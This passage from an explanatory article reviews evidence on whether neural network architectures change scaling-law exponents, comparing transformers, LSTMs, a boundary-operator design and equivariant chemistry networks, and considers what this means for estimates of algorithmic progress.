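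The other two sources are limited width (how many numbers represent each token) and limited depth (the number of layers). Liu and Gore argue that the loss from limited width is inversely proportional to width, and the loss from limited depth is inversely proportional to depth. The number of parameters grows as width squared times depth. With the best balance of the two, depth grows in proportion to width, so parameters grow as width cubed and the exponent for model size is 1/3. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data. When compute is split optimally, parameters and data each grow as its square root, so the exponent for compute is 1/6. Halving the reducible loss would then take 8 times the data and 8 times the parameters, or 64 times the compute.

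Evidence from transformers supports the prediction fairly well. The Chinchilla study reported a data exponent of 0.28, and a later refit of its results gave 0.37, on either side of 1/3. Liu and Gore also got good fits to the Pythia and Farseer model families using the predicted exponents, but a good fit with fixed exponents does not rule out nearby values. They also left out the Chinchilla runs with too little training data, because they expect the law to hold only for large, well-trained models.

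The hypothesis supports Baidu on architecture but contradicts its other main finding, that the exponent depends on the problem domain. A hidden loss floor could explain some of the disagreement, but it cannot easily explain the results for Baidu's word models. For a true exponent of 1/3 to look like 0.0656 over a 400-fold range, about 92% of the loss on the largest subset would have to be irreducible, and the middle of the curve would fall about 7% below a straight line, which the team would have noticed. Liu and Gore could reply that Baidu's models were too small for the law to apply, but then the Baidu results would not be evidence for fixed exponents either. The back-translation result is also a problem for them, because the fall from 0.27 to 0.2 is larger than the estimated noise.

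Baidu's comparison of optimisers fits the hypothesis better. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) analyses a toy model with a single softmax layer. Different optimisers give different exponents for loss against training steps, but the best achievable data exponent is 1/3 for all of them. The data can still change the exponent, which rises above 1/3 if few examples lie close to the boundary between two answers.

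Architecture could also change the exponent. Liu and Gore derive their depth term by assuming that layers do similar work and average out one another's errors, which matches their observations of current models. Their analysis also allows for layers that act as successive small steps of one smooth process, in which case the depth term falls as the inverse cube of depth. The same calculation then raises the exponent for model size from 1/3 to 3/7 and the compute exponent from 1/6 to 3/16, so an architecture whose layers worked this way would have a steeper scaling curve.

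## Later evidence that some architectures change the exponent

Baidu measured error against the amount of data, while most of the later studies that found a change in slope measured it against compute. To turn a data exponent into a compute exponent, suppose the best model size for m training examples grows as m^p. Compute is roughly proportional to model size times the number of examples processed, so if every model makes the same number of passes over its data, compute grows as m^(1+p). An error that falls as m^(−β) then has

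compute exponent = β/(1 + p)

In Baidu's character models, p was 0.78 with SGD and 0.92 with Adam. Combined with the data exponents of 0.0936 and 0.0954, these values give compute exponents of about 0.053 and 0.050, which Hestness and colleagues did not report. Adam has the slightly larger data exponent but the slightly smaller compute exponent because its best models grow faster with the data. The difference in compute exponents changes the loss by only about 2% over a thousandfold increase in compute, and p is hard to measure precisely. Still, models with nearly equal data exponents can have different compute exponents, so a study that finds different compute exponents does not necessarily contradict Baidu's study.

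### Early signs

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found evidence for and against Baidu's claim. A transformer's depth relative to its width made little difference at a given number of parameters. But transformers improved faster than LSTMs as the models grew, because they made better use of long contexts. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, found that transformers also scaled more steeply than LSTMs in models of speech.

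*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures using more than 100 trained models and found that the best architecture changed with scale. The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the standard transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher loss at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). Between two of the sizes tested, the Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less computation, improved by about 3%, while the standard transformer improved by about 8%. Architectures similar to the standard transformer mostly scaled like it.

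These slopes are only a rough guide to exponents. The team trained every model for the same number of steps, so compute rose only with model size, and they did not look for the best balance of model size and data. They used one optimiser and learning-rate schedule throughout, which may have suited some architectures better than others.

### Transformers against LSTMs

Gundlach and colleagues ran a more direct test by training three kinds of language model on the same web text: an LSTM, a modern transformer, and an older-style transformer. They made the older-style transformer by reverting the modern one's activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule to earlier versions. For each kind of model, they searched for good learning rates at 11 sizes and fitted a rule for how the rate should change with size. They then took the best loss at each level of compute,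 subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the remainder.

The compute exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the irreducible part, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the modern transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4 but increases its advantage over the older transformer by only about 11%.

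Most of the changes they tested fit Baidu's claim. The four transformer changes together saved about a quarter of the compute at small scale and hardly affected the slope. The optimiser comparison also fits Baidu's result. A transformer trained with SGD needed 1.67 times the compute of one trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, but the two scaled alike. The SGD runs were less stable, however. The exception is the move from LSTM to transformer, a much larger change of design than any in Baidu's word or speech experiments.

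The models were very small, with at most 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. In the largest LSTM, about 19 million of those parameters belong to the table that turns tokens into numbers, leaving little more than a million for the recurrent layer. The multipliers also depend on the fitted lines, which gave 7.9 at the easier threshold, while individual training curves gave 5.9. The largest LSTM seems to have used roughly 10^17 operations, but the LSTM's fitted line reaches the harder threshold at several times that number, so the multiplier of 29 appears to involve some extrapolation.

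The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. It kept a single layer at every size, while the transformer gained layers as it widened. Gundlach and colleagues used one layer because a two-layer LSTM did worse at every size and had a flatter curve. But they took most of the LSTM's other settings from a 2017 study, and its training signal reached back only 32 tokens in sequences of 128. They accept that a more extensive search could improve the LSTM's scaling. The choice of irreducible loss seems to matter less, because varying it from 1.6 to 2.2 changed the exponents relatively little.

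A modest tuning error probably would not explain a gap of 0.026 between exponents. The gap is also compatible with Bansal and colleagues' finding that a transformer and a hybrid shared the same data exponent, because their hybrid was still half transformer and they measured scaling with data, not compute.

### Changes within the transformer

The move to transformers happened only once, so it matters whether smaller design changes can also affect the exponent. Chen and colleagues tested two such changes and found that both did.

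In a standard transformer, each block of layers adds its output to a running signal that passes through the whole network. The signal gets larger as it goes, so each later block contributes a smaller share, and deep blocks may do almost nothing. Chen and colleagues divide the network into three parts and insert a "boundary operator" before the second and the third:

new signal = Norm(h) + αe

Here h is the running signal, Norm rescales it to a standard size, e is the output of the first part of the network, and α is a fixed weight. The rescaling lets later blocks contribute fully again, and adding e gives them information about the input again. The operator adds no trained parameters and very little computation.

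The second change makes the network deeper during training. The model starts with two copies of its middle part, each with its own parameters. Somewhere between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training, the team duplicates both copies, and all four then train separately. The idea is that a network learns simple patterns first and does not need its full depth until later, so a shallow start saves compute. This version also includes the boundary operator.

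| Design | Compute multiplier at 10^18 operations | At 10^20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Operator and extra depth from the start | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Operator and depth added during training | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| Extra depth only | about 1.08 | about 1.08 |

All multipliers are relative to a standard transformer. The first three rise with scale. The last stays flat, as does the benefit of giving repeated parts separate parameters instead of shared ones, so several changes in this study were still consistent with Baidu's claim. The exponents are close, at 0.1113 for the standard transformer and 0.1168 for the design that grows. Growth is arguably as much a training method as an architecture, so the boundary operator is a clearer counterexample to Baidu's claim, though its effect is smaller.

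The operator's advantage became a constant factor when the team made models wider without making them deeper. This fits their explanation that deeper networks waste more of their blocks and so have more to gain from the operator. They also estimated how many blocks a network runs before its prediction comes close to the final one. For two networks of equal depth at 10^20 operations, the estimate was 24 blocks with the operator and 20 without it.

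### Tuning and the size of the effect

Settings that suit one architecture may not suit another. When Chen and colleagues trained the boundary-operator model with the standard transformer's settings, its improvement in the scaling exponent disappeared and only a constant advantage remained. They therefore tuned each architecture's settings separately, including the learning rate and the ratio of data to parameters.

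Poor tuning can also exaggerate a gain. When the team reused each design's small-model settings at larger sizes, several of the new designs beat the standard transformer by more than they did with properly scaled settings. The standard transformer's best learning rate falls fastest with size, so a fixed rate hurt its results most. The same kind of error might have made two different slopes look equal in Baidu's comparisons.

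One concern is that the team estimated the irreducible loss from the standard transformer and applied that value to every design. If the value was too high, the better design would look steeper even if the true exponents were equal. This problem mostly doesn't affect the multipliers in the table, because the team calculated them by comparing compute at equal measured losses. If the designs had the same exponent and the same irreducible loss, the multipliers would have stayed constant, but they rose. The designs could still have equal exponents if their irreducible losses differ. However, irreducible loss is supposed to be a property of the text, so a difference between designs would need its own explanation.

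The short range of compute is a more serious weakness. Between 10^18 and 10^20 operations, the rise from 1.12 to 1.25 corresponds to a change of only about 1.2% in reducible loss, or roughly 0.01 to 0.02 in absolute terms. A repeat of one standard run differed by just 0.0003, so chance is unlikely to explain the change, but a tuning error could. Halving or doubling the standard transformer's learning rate raised its loss by about 0.015 on average, and the team fitted the rule for scaling that rate on models with 8 to 10 layers before applying it to models with up to 20. If the rule sets the rate badly for the largest standard transformers, that error accounts for some of the apparent gain in exponent.

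Other results make this less likely to be the full explanation. The growing design had a similar advantage in exponent on a second dataset, and adding depth during training also helped without the boundary operator. The team then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter version of the growing design with about eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and its loss was 0.03 below the forecast.

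That is a good test of the growing design's own curve, but the team did not train a standard transformer at the same scale. The estimated multiplier of 1.8 at that scale therefore compares the new design with a forecast for the old one. If the standard transformer would also have beaten its forecast, the true multiplier could be smaller. The large model also matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of language tasks using roughly a twentieth of the compute. This is weak evidence about the exponent, because the two models used different training data and much else had changed since GPT-3.

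Chen and colleagues also found that the advantage of Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, stayed constant when only width increased but shrank when width and depth increased together. Baidu's finding about optimisers may therefore hold for only some pairs of them.

### Building in the symmetry of a task

The largest differences in exponents between architectures come from chemistry, and they include differences in the data exponent, which is the one Baidu measured. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the energy of a molecule and the force on each of its atoms. If the molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. A network can learn this rule from examples, or its architecture can guarantee it, in which case the network is called equivariant.

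They used 34 million molecules to compare an unconstrained network with three equivariant ones. EGNN represents directions as vectors that rotate with the molecule. GemNet-OC uses distances and angles among up to four atoms, and eSEN uses more detailed descriptions of direction.

| Network | Data exponent | Model-size exponent | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.142 |
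| EGNN | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 |
| GemNet-OC | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.255 |
| eSEN | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.403 |

When data is the bottleneck, halving the loss takes about 9.4 times as much data for the unconstrained network and 2.5 times as much for eSEN. A change in a constant factor could not plausibly explain this difference. Within eSEN, more detailed directional features also gave a larger compute exponent.

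Training a network to respect rotational symmetry was a poor substitute for building the symmetry into its architecture. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the unconstrained network on rotated copies of each molecule and penalised it for wrong predictions on them. Its data exponent rose slightly, its model-size exponent fell, and its compute exponent did not change.

The method has some weaknesses. The researchers took several points from each training run, whereas Baidu trained a new model for each point. For the networks they tuned, they tried only three learning rates and chose the highest of the three, and they took eSEN's settings from earlier work. The models also had to fit on one graphics processor. Better tuning might change the exponents somewhat, but closing the gap between 0.31 and 0.75 would take a large change. An earlier study of a different geometric task gives a stronger reason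 for caution. It found larger model-size exponents for unconstrained networks, so the benefit may not extend to every problem with a symmetry.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the geometric theory of Bahri and colleagues. If the exponent is proportional to 1/d, where d is the dimension of the data, removing rotation should raise it only slightly. The average molecule had about 27 atoms and so about 81 coordinates, of which rotation accounts for three. Going from 81 dimensions to 78 would raise the exponent by about 4%, but the measured exponent more than doubled between the unconstrained network and eSEN.

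*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) proposes a more flexible model, in which the exponent depends on the order in which a network learns the parts of a task. Suppose the parts are ranked by importance, the error from missing part j is proportional to j^(−b), and the network has learned N parts in all. It has learned every part up to about rank N^ρ, and the rest of the N are scattered further down the ranking. The exponent can then lie anywhere from ρ(b − 1) to the smaller of b − 1 and ρb. For b = 1.6 and ρ = 0.25, the range is 0.15 to 0.40. Two architectures could therefore have different exponents on the same data because one leaves gaps that add more error. The model is idealised, and nobody has yet used a measured order of learning to predict the exponents of large networks.

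Wang also cites experiments on artificial languages with a nested structure, where convolutional networks scaled faster than transformers because their design matched that structure. The results on molecules show the same pattern, so an architecture seems most likely to change the exponent when it builds in something about the task that other designs must keep learning from examples.

### Exponents and progress over time

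Different exponents also complicate estimates of how fast AI methods improve. Ho and colleagues had estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues reproduced only a small part of this gain at small scale. When they extended their fitted curves to a typical 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the total gain was 3,360 times, including a factor of 352 from the move from LSTMs to early transformers. But the total is sensitive to the exponents because the curves are extended by about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the exponents changes by 25% in either direction, with the losses at 10^16 operations held fixed, the total can be as low as 485 times or as high as about 35,900 times.

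If the exponents do differ, increasing compute alone can look like an improvement in methods. Gundlach and colleagues considered a fixed transformer design trained with more compute each year. Its efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to a simpler transformer with the same exponent.

Likewise, faster growth in compute or a quick succession of constant-factor improvements could make a laboratory's training loss fall faster from one year to the next, even if its scaling curve has not become steeper.
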